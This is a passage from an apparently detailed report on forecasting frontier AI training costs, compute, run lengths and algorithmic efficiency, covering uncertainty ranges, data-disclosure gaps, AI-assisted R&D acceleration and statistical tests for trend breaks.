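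This method produced the growth rate of 2.4x a year (2.0–2.9x) described earlier. Over four years, the low end compounds to 2.0⁴ = 16x and the high end to 2.9⁴ = 71x, a high-to-low ratio of 4.4. Applied to the estimated $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023, this range gives $640 million to $2.8 billion in March 2027.

They also calculated what each run would have cost at cloud rental prices. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the paper's first version, reported that this cost grew 2.6x a year. The paper's current version gives 2.5x, with an interval of 2.1x to 3.1x. Cloud prices make each run look about twice as expensive, but doubling every cost does not change the growth rate.

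| Cost measure | Models | Growth a year (90% interval) | High ÷ low after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4x (2.0–2.9x) | 4.4 |
| The same, without Google's TPUs | 22 | 3.0x (2.4–3.7x) | 5.6 |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5x (2.1–3.1x) | 4.7 |
| Hardware purchase | 40 | 2.5x (2.1–3.0x) | 4.2 |

Removing models trained on TPUs raises the central four-year forecast from 33x to 81x, a much larger change than switching to cloud prices makes. Google does not sell TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost. They averaged a low figure based on manufacturing costs and a high one based on comparable GPUs, which gave about $5,000 a chip for every generation. Excluding these models removes some doubtful prices from the sample, but it also removes one of the largest developers.

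Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives a higher growth rate for training costs of 3.5x a year, with no interval. This is above the whole range of 2.0–2.9x and raises the central four-year forecast from 33x to 150x. The rate is consistent with the compute trend, because compute growth of 5x a year divided by price-performance growth of 1.35–1.49x implies cost growth of 3.4–3.7x. Much of the gap between 2.4x and 3.5x probably comes from the choice of models and dates. Cottier and colleagues' data start five years earlier and include game-playing systems as well as language models. A forecaster using 2.4x for spending and 5x for compute would be combining trends from different sets of models.

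Compute spending in company accounts includes experiments and serving customers as well as training runs, so it can rise quickly even if the cost of the largest training run does not. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

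### Why six systems give a poor range

An earlier study estimated much lower growth for large models. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated that costs grew 0.49 OOM a year, or 3.1x, across all systems between 2009 and 2022, but only 0.2 OOM, or 1.6x, for large-scale systems, with a 90% interval of 0.1 to 0.4 OOM. Two methods gave the large-scale estimate. One used the average GPU price-performance at the time for 25 systems, and the other used the prices of the chips that trained six systems. Over four years, costs would grow 91x at 0.49 OOM a year and 6.3x at 0.2.

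A line through six points depends heavily on the first and last. If the six systems were evenly spaced between September 2016 and May 2022, and the first had cost ten times as much as the trend implied, the fitted slope would fall by about 0.13 OOM a year, enough to turn 0.33 into 0.2. With 25 evenly spaced systems over the slightly longer period of the larger sample, the same outlier would lower the slope by only 0.03. The study suggests that very expensive early systems such as AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero had this kind of effect, making later ones look less extreme. It recommends giving the six-system result much less weight than the others.

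The published result for the six systems also looks inconsistent. The study lists costs of $200 at the start of the trend and $70,000 at the end, which imply growth of about 0.45 OOM a year instead of the stated 0.2. In its other samples, the start and end costs match the stated slopes. The interval of 0.1–0.4 is also the same as the one for 25 systems, although an estimate from six should be much less certain.

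Growth rates estimated from only a few models can be very uncertain. Epoch AI fitted a trend to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models and found that compute grew 10.9x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.0x to 62.6x. Over four years, the compute forecasts from the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of about 60,000. A forecaster with five or six models should use a larger group to set the range and treat the small group as a check.

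The forecast in the 2023 study depended heavily on the choice of sample. At growth of 0.49 OOM a year, the most expensive run would cost more than $233 billion, about 1% of US output, in 2032. The author's best guess for reaching that cost was 2040, based on growth of 0.2 OOM a year from an adjusted starting cost. The current rate of 3.5x a year, or 0.54 OOM, is faster than both.

### Longer runs cannot drive growth indefinitely

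Training compute can grow because developers buy more hardware or run it for longer. Amortised cost already reflects both, since a longer run uses up more of the hardware's value. A forecaster who multiplies growth in amortised cost by growth in run duration therefore counts longer runs twice. If run duration grows 1.4x a year, this makes a four-year forecast 3.8 times too high.

Using the cluster's purchase cost avoids that error. Cottier and colleagues estimate that this cost grew 2.5x a year. Dividing amortised cost growth of 2.4x by growth in training time of 1.2x should give roughly the same rate, but it gives 2.0x. They attribute the difference to the models included in each calculation. Applying their interval for purchase-cost growth to the earlier $3 billion cluster gives $58 billion to $243 billion after four years, a much narrower range than Epoch AI's judgement-based scenarios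 for 2030.

Run duration needs a limit as well as a growth rate. A developer with a fixed release date can wait for better chips and algorithms, but waiting leaves less time for training. If this progress raises effective compute per dollar at a continuous rate r, a run of length L achieves effective compute proportional to L × e^(−rL), which is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes yearly growth of 3x in algorithmic efficiency and 1.35x in hardware price-performance, so r is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty about both rates gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

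*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* finds that the lengths of past runs are consistent with all but the shortest of Epoch AI's upper limits, but do not support the model behind those limits of how developers choose a run's length. Nine months is therefore a reasonable but not firm limit for planning.

Epoch AI estimates that training time grows 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. Starting from 100-day runs, that interval gives runs of 286 to 506 days after four years, all above the nine-month limit of about 274 days. A better four-year range is 100 to 274 days, a swing of 2.7. Epoch AI assumed a wider range, two to nine months, in its study of whether scaling can continue to 2030.

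Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates how fast compute would have grown if training runs had stayed the same length. For each of the 19 frontier language models with known training times, it uses compute divided by training time to calculate what the same hardware could have done in a year. This hypothetical compute grew 3.2x a year (90% interval 2.3–4.3x), compared with 4.8x (4.1–5.6x) for the actual compute of all 42 models in the sample.

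The next table applies these rates to the earlier 100-day run of 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Assumption about run length | Growth over four years | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 days | 105x | 3.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Rises to 274 days and stops | 287x | 8.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Keeps rising, so compute grows 4.8x a year | 531x | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |

To match the last row with hardware growth of 3.2x, the run would have to last almost 17 months.

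The fixed-length rate is uncertain because fewer than half of the models have a known training time. In the same Epoch AI analysis, the computing power used for frontier training grows about 2.4x a year, similar to the 2.3x growth in the world's stock of Nvidia computing power. The 2.4x matches the product of the growth rates of chip speed and chip numbers in Epoch AI's breakdown since 2018. At that rate, a run that stayed at 100 days would use only 33 times as much compute after four years, instead of 105 times. Developers can outpace the growth in the world's stock by giving the largest run a bigger share of it, but they cannot increase that share forever.

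### Undisclosed and late estimates

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined public data on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a training compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems did not, including every closed system from 2026. Costa chose the systems for an attempted analysis of compute and capability, so these shares do not describe the whole industry.

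For many open-weight models, an outsider can estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the pieces of text the model learned from). Closed developers often publish neither number, so the models missing from the data differ systematically from the others, and Costa warns against treating the gaps as random. If the undisclosed models are the largest, estimates based on the disclosed ones will understate how fast frontier compute is growing.

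Undisclosed compute can look like a slowdown. Suppose the largest run grows by 0.70 OOM, or 5x, every year for seven years, but the developer of the seventh year's run does not disclose its compute. The largest known run then stays the same that year.

- A regression on the seven values gives growth of 4.2x a year instead of 5x.
- The average yearly change gives only 3.8x.
- The yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.29 OOM, although the real growth never varied.

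If the developer of the eighth run discloses its compute promptly, the record jumps 25-fold in one year, which looks like a boom. Leaving the seventh value blank would have given the right growth rate throughout. Blanks are harder to keep in a list of the five or ten largest known models, because smaller disclosed models take the places of undisclosed ones.

The public record may now have this problem. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of 5x a year would have raised the largest run to about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP over those 14 months. It is unclear from the record whether a run that large took place without a public estimate or growth slowed. A forecaster should end the estimation window before disclosure drops off, then refit the same window as late estimates arrive to see how much they change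 the result.

Missing data also lowered the earlier breakdown's estimate of compute growth, 3.65x a year. Epoch AI got 4.27x a year when it fitted a trend to the product of chip speed, chip numbers and training time, using only models with data on all three. After four years, the higher rate gives almost twice as much compute as the lower one.

### Errors in single models and errors in the trend

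An estimate for one model can be far off without much effect on the trend. For a single model's amortised cost, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate if the model was trained on GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times if it was trained on TPUs. They checked their method against OPT-175B, a Meta model whose training log implies a cost of $1.98 million. Their amortised estimate was $700,000 and their cloud estimate $1.5 million.

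If the estimates for all models are too low by the same factor, the growth rate is still right. Cottier and colleagues varied the rate at which hardware loses value from 0.10 to 0.18 OOM a year, which changed costs by −15% to +10% on average but had no significant effect on the growth rate. Errors that change over time matter more because they distort the growth rate. A twofold error in the starting cost makes every forecast wrong by a factor of two, whereas using a growth rate of 2.4x a year when the true rate is 3.0x makes the forecast too low by a factor of 2.4 after four years and 9.3 after ten.

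Errors in single estimates also contribute to the scatter around the trend line. The amortised cost trend explained 58% of the variation, which implies scatter with a standard deviation of about 0.75 OOM if the models were spread evenly over eight years. The 90% ranges for single estimates imply standard deviations of roughly 0.34 OOM for GPUs and 0.42 OOM for TPUs. Since variances add, estimation error could account for about a quarter of the variance in the scatter, or less if the models share some errors. The rest reflects real differences between models.

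### Widening the range without double counting

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the compute of the largest training run four years from now, but the last reliable estimate is 14 months old. Two approaches are reasonable. The forecaster can extrapolate from the old estimate over the full 5.2 years, and the longer horizon already covers the uncertainty about today's largest run. Or they can estimate today's largest run indirectly, for example from the developer's known chips, and add the error in that estimate to a four-year forecast.

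The table uses the random-walk formula with the same values as before (14 past changes and a yearly variation of 0.25 OOM). It assumes a 90% probability that the indirect estimate is accurate to within a factor of three.

| Method | 90% range, factor either way |
|---|---|
| Four years from a known starting value | 8.6 |
| 5.2 years from the last reliable estimate | 12 |
| Indirect estimate of today's run, then four years | 11 |
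| 5.2 years, plus the error in the indirect estimate | 16 |
| Four-year factor multiplied by three | 26 |

The factors of 16 and 26 are both too wide. The factor of 16 includes the uncertainty about today's largest run twice. The factor of 26 is reached only if the starting estimate and the four-year forecast are both at the same extreme, which is unlikely if their errors are independent. The variances of independent errors add, so the total is 0.321 for the forecast plus 0.084 for the starting estimate, or 0.405. Multiplying the square root of that total by 1.645 gives 1.05 OOM, a factor of 11.

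A forecaster who has both an extrapolation and an indirect estimate of today's run should average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. In this example, that narrows the range to a factor of about 10.

The yearly variation may also need correcting for estimation error. If each yearly value has an independent error with variance e², every change between years includes two such errors, which raise its variance by 2e². If the yearly values are accurate to within a factor of 1.5 with 90% probability, subtracting 2e² lowers the yearly variation from 0.25 to 0.20 OOM. The forecaster then adds e² back once for the error in the starting value, and the four-year range narrows from a factor of 8.6 to about 6. If the values were accurate only to within a factor of two, 2e² would exceed the total variance of the yearly changes. This would mean that the errors were smaller than assumed or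 that many of them were correlated across years.

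## Ranges for algorithmic efficiency

Unlike chip prices, algorithmic efficiency can't be observed directly, so researchers infer it from existing models. For each model they need the training compute, the release date and a measure of capability, usually scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). Long records are rare because closed developers often keep training compute secret, and a benchmark stops separating models once the best ones score close to 100%.

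### Two ways to infer efficiency

One way to estimate efficiency growth is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. With few models, the slope can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out in a survey for its Gradient Updates newsletter that those two models alone imply efficiency growth by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year.

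The other method fits one equation to compute, capability and date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The parameter k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Comparing models trained with the same recipe, using three generations of Meta's Llama models, gave an average estimate of 0.168 for k. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

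That result depends heavily on k. Frontier capability grew 0.55 units a year from compute and algorithms together, so the equation implies:

ln(efficiency growth) = capability growth ÷ k − ln(compute growth)

The table applies this to each estimate of k, assuming that compute grows 5x a year.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Efficiency growth a year from the formula | Published estimate (95% interval) |
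|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 3.1x | 4x (1–10x) |
| Llama | 0.18 | 4.2x | 5x (2–10x) |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 5.3x | 6x (1–50x across the three) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 20x (7–50x) |

Each generation contributes only four models. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. The formula also subtracts compute growth, so a forecaster who underestimates compute growth will overestimate efficiency growth by the same factor.

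### What the main estimates measure

Forecasters usually take the rate of 3x a year from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and includes only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. With updated data, Epoch AI gives the 3x rate a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x. The newer rate of 6x is based on models from 2023 onwards, whose scores also reflect post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

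Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the cost of running models. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate algorithms, they kept only open-weight models, whose prices competition should hold close to cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. About 3x a year remained. (A forecast that used the 5–10x alongside a price-performance term would count hardware progress twice.)

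Inference efficiency can change differently from training efficiency. For example, a developer can use extra compute to train a small model that is cheaper to run, which raises inference efficiency but lowers training efficiency.

The highest of the main estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher measured how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a given score falls after the first model reaches it.

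| Study | Period | What it measures | Growth a year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for equal performance | 3x | 81x |
| Ho and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Training compute for equal capability, from frontier models | 6x | 1,300x |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Least training compute that reaches an existing capability | 16–60x | 66,000x to 13 million x |
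| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Computation to run an open model at equal performance | 3x | 81x |

The two rates of 3x match only by coincidence, since one is for pre-training over a decade and the other is for running models over 18 months. Anthropic has also published an informal estimate of 3x a year for post-training. If pre-training and post-training each improved 3x a year and their gains multiplied, the total would be 9x a year.

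### Catch-up and frontier progress

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a model has already reached. Frontier progress is the extra capability that better algorithms give the most advanced models for a given growth in compute.

Catch-up can be much faster because later developers can learn from the first model. In distillation, they train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute, a 33-fold gain. Distillation does not help a developer train the first model at a new level of capability, because there is no larger model to learn from yet.

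Scher measured catch-up using capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. He fitted a separate line for each score threshold. The median line showed growth of 16x a year. A weighted average, using weights he chose by judgement, gave 57x, which he rounded to 60x. Individual lines ranged from about 2x to 30,000x.

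A critic objected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so almost any later model would look efficient beside them. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. The critic withdrew the claim but noted that removing two models had still changed the average considerably. The critic also argued that the estimated catch-up rates are still too high because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks.

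Scher acknowledged a related weakness, which is that he had no good compute estimate for OpenAI's o1 and so could not include it. o1 was the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute than Grok 3, so including it might have made the line for that level start lower and fall less steeply. The median of 16x is the safer estimate for catch-up because a few extreme lines hardly affect it.

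DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much, and gave an 80% range of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic forecast 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The data site Globaia notes that version 5 of the index re-scored only the newest models, so anyone scoring these forecasts now has to use the old version.

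### Disagreement between studies is not variation over time

The full spread of published estimates is too wide to be a useful sensitivity range. In Epoch AI's survey, the estimates and their error bars run from about 1.1x to 300x a year, which compounds over four years to a range of roughly 1.5x to 8 billion x.

The range of 1.8x to 5.3x a year that Epoch AI cited in 2025 looks more manageable, with a ratio of about 75 between its high and low ends after four years. This ratio is right if the true growth rate is constant and lies somewhere in that range, because a forecaster who picks the wrong rate repeats the same error every year. If the rate instead varied independently from year to year within the range, fast and slow years would partly cancel. The range in orders of magnitude would then double over four years instead of quadrupling, and the ratio would be only 8.7.

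Neither ratio follows from the published estimates, because the studies measure different quantities. Suppose pre-training efficiency grew exactly 3x every year and catch-up efficiency exactly 16x. Neither growth rate would have varied, yet estimates of the two would differ by a factor of 5.3 after one year and more than 800 after four. A range based on that gap would reflect the choice of definition, not historical variation.

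Differences in period have a similar effect. According to the survey's figures, early reasoning models brought a one-time efficiency gain of roughly 10x on some benchmarks. If efficiency otherwise grows 3x a year, average growth is 9.5x a year over a two-year window that includes this gain, and 3.8x a year over a ten-year window that includes it. Part of the gap between estimates for 2012–2023 and for 2023–2025 may therefore come from a single change in training methods.

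Besides these differences, the estimates contain ordinary error, some of which the studies share. Ho and colleagues and Scher both used Epoch AI's compute estimates, and Gundlach and colleagues used Epoch's benchmark results. The survey's author also co-wrote several of the studies, so their agreement on growth of "several times" a year is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent. His best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and he expects this guess to change.

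He tests that guess against two models, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. They came out almost six years apart, so growth of 10x a year implies a nearly million-fold gain, although their designs look fairly similar. Better training data may explain much of the difference. A forecaster can use one term for gains from both data and algorithms if the forecast has no separate term for data quality.

### When better algorithms and more compute go together

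Selection bias is a problem for any method that compares different developers. Models trained with more compute may also have better algorithms, because the same companies can afford both. A regression that doesn't control for this attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute, so it overestimates k and therefore underestimates efficiency growth.

As Ho and colleagues expected, estimating k from all models with known compute, instead of from families with a common recipe, gave a higher k (0.22) and slower efficiency growth at the capability frontier (2.7x a year, 95% interval 1.1x to 6.5x).

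The bias can be strong and can run in either direction, as an example with two developers shows. If k is at its average of 0.168, capability grows by 0.55 a year and compute grows 5x a year, then efficiency grows 5.3x a year. One developer uses ten times as much compute as the other, and a researcher estimates k from the difference between their models.

- If the larger developer's algorithms are three times as efficient, the estimated k is 0.25 and efficiency growth appears to be 1.8x a year.
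- If they are only a third as efficient, the estimated k is 0.088 and efficiency growth appears to be about 100x a year.

The second case could arise if a shortage of chips pushes smaller developers to economise. The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. According to Epoch AI's survey, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the result much too high or too low, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

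Catch-up estimates have their own selection problem because they use only the model with the least compute at each capability level. That model is often selected because someone underestimated its compute, so random errors in compute do not cancel out. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200x a year until he corrected a few wrong entries.

### Gains that depend on scale

The calculations so far have assumed that a new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* drops that assumption. It compared LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with modern transformers, the design behind current language models. For the same result, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

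Between those two points, the saving grows roughly with the 0.42 power of compute. If compute grows 5x a year, the saving from this one invention grows about 2x a year (5^0.42), even if nobody invents anything else. If compute growth slows to 2.4x a year, the saving grows only about 1.4x a year. A forecaster who varies compute growth but holds efficiency growth fixed will miss this effect of compute on efficiency.

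Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total saving exceeds 20,000x, or 2.23x a year. Most of it comes from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI acknowledges in its survey that the evidence for such large savings is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the figure for 10²³ requires extrapolating by at least five orders of magnitude. The $3 billion training run in the earlier example is more than three orders of magnitude larger than 10²³ FLOP.

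Scale also affects the choice of base year. A forecast that measures effective compute from 2026 compares future models with 2026 algorithms, which already include the transformer, so running transformers at a larger scale adds training compute but no efficiency gain. The past rate of efficiency gains will continue only if developers keep finding new methods, and it may overstate future progress if much of it came from scaling up a few old ones.

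### Fix the definition, then set the range

Before choosing a low and a high value, the forecaster has to decide what the efficiency term means:

- Does it describe the most capable models or the cheapest way to match an existing one?
- Does it include post-training?
- Do savings from distillation count?
- At what compute scale does it apply, and which tests measure capability?

Ho and colleagues' estimate from frontier models is the closest published measure for the effective compute of the largest training runs. It assumes that gains are the same at every scale and excludes distilled models, though including them lowers the rate only from 6x to 5x a year. With the same definition, other methods of analysis give central rates of 2.7x with all models pooled, 4x to 20x with the separate Llama generations, and 20x with an ordinary regression on compute and date. A range of 3x to 20x a year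 roughly covers these results.

Over four years, that range compounds to between 81x and 160,000x, a ratio of about 2,000. The earlier range of 1.8x to 5.3x gave a ratio of 75, so fixing the definition has made the range much wider. The earlier range was narrow partly because it did not fully reflect the uncertainty about k.

Capability data offer a partial check, because they show one quantity changing over time. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability grew 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. If k is 0.168 and compute grew 5x a year throughout, efficiency growth would have risen from 1.6x to 12x a year. The high rate is 7.4 times the low one, close to the ratio of 6.7 between 3x and 20x. The change may not be entirely real, because their method detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. Reasoning models, which spread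 soon after April 2024, also use more computation to answer each question, so some of the later gain may not come from more efficient training.

The range is much narrower if the forecast is about capability. If k is 0.20, effective compute has grown about 16x a year, and if k is 0.12, about 98x. Both values reproduce the same past capability growth of 0.55 units a year, because a lower k means that each doubling of effective compute adds less capability. If compute growth slowed from 5x to 2.4x a year and efficiency growth continued, capability growth would fall to 0.40 units a year with the higher k and 0.46 with the lower one. The forecaster should therefore change k and efficiency growth together, because combining the efficiency growth from one estimate with the k from another would produce capability forecasts that neither estimate supports.

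Forecasts of catch-up need a different range, one for how fast the compute needed to match today's best model will fall. Scher's central estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x, but this is his judgement about the coming year only. If the interval is compounded over four years, its upper end is 100 million times its lower end, which is too wide to help with planning. A one-year forecast, or a fixed target with a record of past results, will be more useful.

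### Whether AI assistance has changed the rate

AI systems now help write the code and run the experiments behind new models, so efficiency may grow faster than it did in the historical data. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants try to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as they can. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster by 2026, an average speedup of 4.4% each.

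METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that people spend very roughly $2,500 of labour on each further 1% gain in speed. It then let AI agents work on the problem and calculated that people become more cost-effective than the agents at a budget between $0 and $3,000. The agents therefore added little to a contest in which people had already made a lot of progress, although one small training task cannot show how much AI helps inside a large company.

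METR found a much larger effect at Anthropic after spending eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on its version of Epoch AI's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. According to Globaia, the rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

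The estimate depends on which models it includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that adding newer internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. That lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025 and has since caught up, but it may be too low if other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different analysis choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval.

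Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's own team disagreed on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to determine by how much.

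The figure of 1.9 measures the speed of capability growth, so a forecaster cannot just multiply an efficiency rate by it. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, speeding up capability growth by a factor of s raises the yearly growth factor of effective compute to the power of s. Suppose compute grew 5x a year and efficiency 3x, so effective compute grew 15x. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and if compute still grows 5x a year, the yearly growth factor for efficiency has to become 15ˢ ÷ 5.

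| Speed-up in capability growth | Implied efficiency growth a year |
|---|---|
| None | 3x |
| 1.3 (low end of METR's judgement) | 6.8x |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 8.9x |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 34x |
| 3 (high end of METR's judgement) | 675x |

The higher rates are probably too high for the efficiency term. Models may score better because they reason for longer before answering or because developers tuned them to the tests, and the calculation counts all such gains as training efficiency. It also uses the industry's rate of compute growth, which may differ from Anthropic's.

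How long the speed-up lasts matters even more than its size. If efficiency grew 34x for one year and then returned to 3x, the four-year gain would be about 930x. If it grew 34x every year, the gain would be about 1,400,000x. One year of data is not enough to tell which is closer. Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump in capability followed by growth at the old rate, but thezvi argues that the internal models rule this out. Globaia reports that even if growth has become faster, the data fit a one-time increase to a new steady rate as well as they fit a feedback loop in which each gain speeds up the next.

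## What to do when a trend changes

The ranges so far assume that average growth and the size of the yearly variation around it stay the same. If either has changed, the forecaster has to decide how much of the older record still applies, based on the kind of change.

### Four kinds of change

A shift in level is a single jump, after which growth returns to a normal rate, so it appears as one extreme yearly change among ordinary ones. For example, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, then settled into growth of about 70% a year. The forecast should start from the new level, but the jump should not count towards the growth rate. Including a jump of 0.5 OOM, or 3.2x, in an average of 14 yearly changes adds 0.036 OOM a year, which makes a four-year forecast 39% too high. If the average covers only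 four changes, including the jump, the forecast is 3.2 times what it should be.

When the growth rate shifts, the yearly changes settle around a new average. This moves the centre of the range, and the effect compounds. If growth falls from 0.70 to 0.45 OOM a year, a forecast that still uses the old rate will be too high by a factor of 1.8 after one year and 10 after four.

If yearly changes start to scatter more or less widely around the same average, the range needs a different width. The central forecast may not need to move, as Hansen (2012) points out in *Structural Breaks*. In his model of US GDP, the variance of the errors fell from 14.8 before 1983 to 4.9 afterwards. A range based on the earlier period would have been 1.7 times as wide as it should have been for the later one.

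An approaching physical or financial limit may not show up in the data until growth slows, so evidence for it has to come from outside the series, such as the economic argument against training runs longer than about nine months. Such a limit mainly lowers the top of the range, but it also lowers the centre if the central forecast would exceed it.

### How to look for a break

The illustrative series of 14 yearly changes (average 0.70 OOM, standard deviation 0.25) can serve as a test case.

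The forecaster first plots rolling growth rates. In this series the four-year average peaks at 0.85 OOM a year (7x) early on, falls to 0.48 (3x) in the middle and ends at 0.75. Growth appears to slow after the sixth change. A sudden break is hard to date from this plot because it takes four years to show fully in a four-year average.

The next step is to compare one growth rate with two. Two will always fit at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

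BIC = n × ln(sum of squared errors ÷ n) + (number of fitted parameters) × ln(n)

The model with the lower value is preferred. Splitting the series after the sixth change gives average growth of 0.82 OOM a year before the break and 0.61 after, and reduces the sum of squared errors from 0.810 to 0.667. That lowers the first term by 2.72. But the split needs two extra parameters, a second growth rate and the date of the break, and each adds ln(14), or 2.64, for a total of 5.28. The single growth rate therefore has the lower value. If the date were not counted as a parameter, the split would have a slightly lower value instead.

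This comparison uses yearly changes rather than levels because a random walk wanders away from any straight line. Comparing one-line and two-line fits to its levels will often favour two lines, even if its growth rate never changed.

The last step is a formal test. The Chow test compares growth before and after a date that the forecaster fixed in advance. A forecaster who picks the date by looking at the plot has in effect tried many dates, so the usual threshold is too low. The remedy is to calculate the test statistic at every candidate date and compare the largest with a higher threshold that allows for the search. Hansen recommends leaving out candidate dates in the first and last 15% of the sample, where one side of the split has too few observations. In the illustrative series, the largest statistic is 2.6, again after the sixth change. This is below even the 5% threshold for a date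 fixed in advance, which is 4.7.

The published thresholds were derived for large samples, and in small ones the test finds far too many breaks. Hansen tested a model of US GDP on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011 and got a statistic of 27 and a p-value of 0.008, which looked like strong evidence of a break. He then simulated many series without a break, ran the same search on each, and counted how often the largest statistic was at least as high as in the real data. The p-value rose to 0.106. Anyone testing 14 yearly values should run such a simulation. To test for a break in variability, the forecaster applies the same search to the squared errors. In the GDP data, the evidence for a break in variability remained strong after the simulation.

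Even a real break can be hard to date. Hansen's best estimate for the break in GDP growth was late 1980. One method gave a 90% interval of 1979 to 1982, and another gave 1981 to 2011, which does not include the estimate.

The test is also weakest for the most recent years, where a forecaster most needs it. With 14 changes, the 15% rule excludes roughly the last two years. Other tests exist for the end of a sample, but with only two observations they can detect only a very large break.

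### Epoch AI's test for faster progress

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a break in capability instead of compute. It uses four measures with data mostly from 2023 onwards:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
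- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, and another was a line with a break that was included only if it improved the BIC. A third was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The other five curved upwards at various rates.

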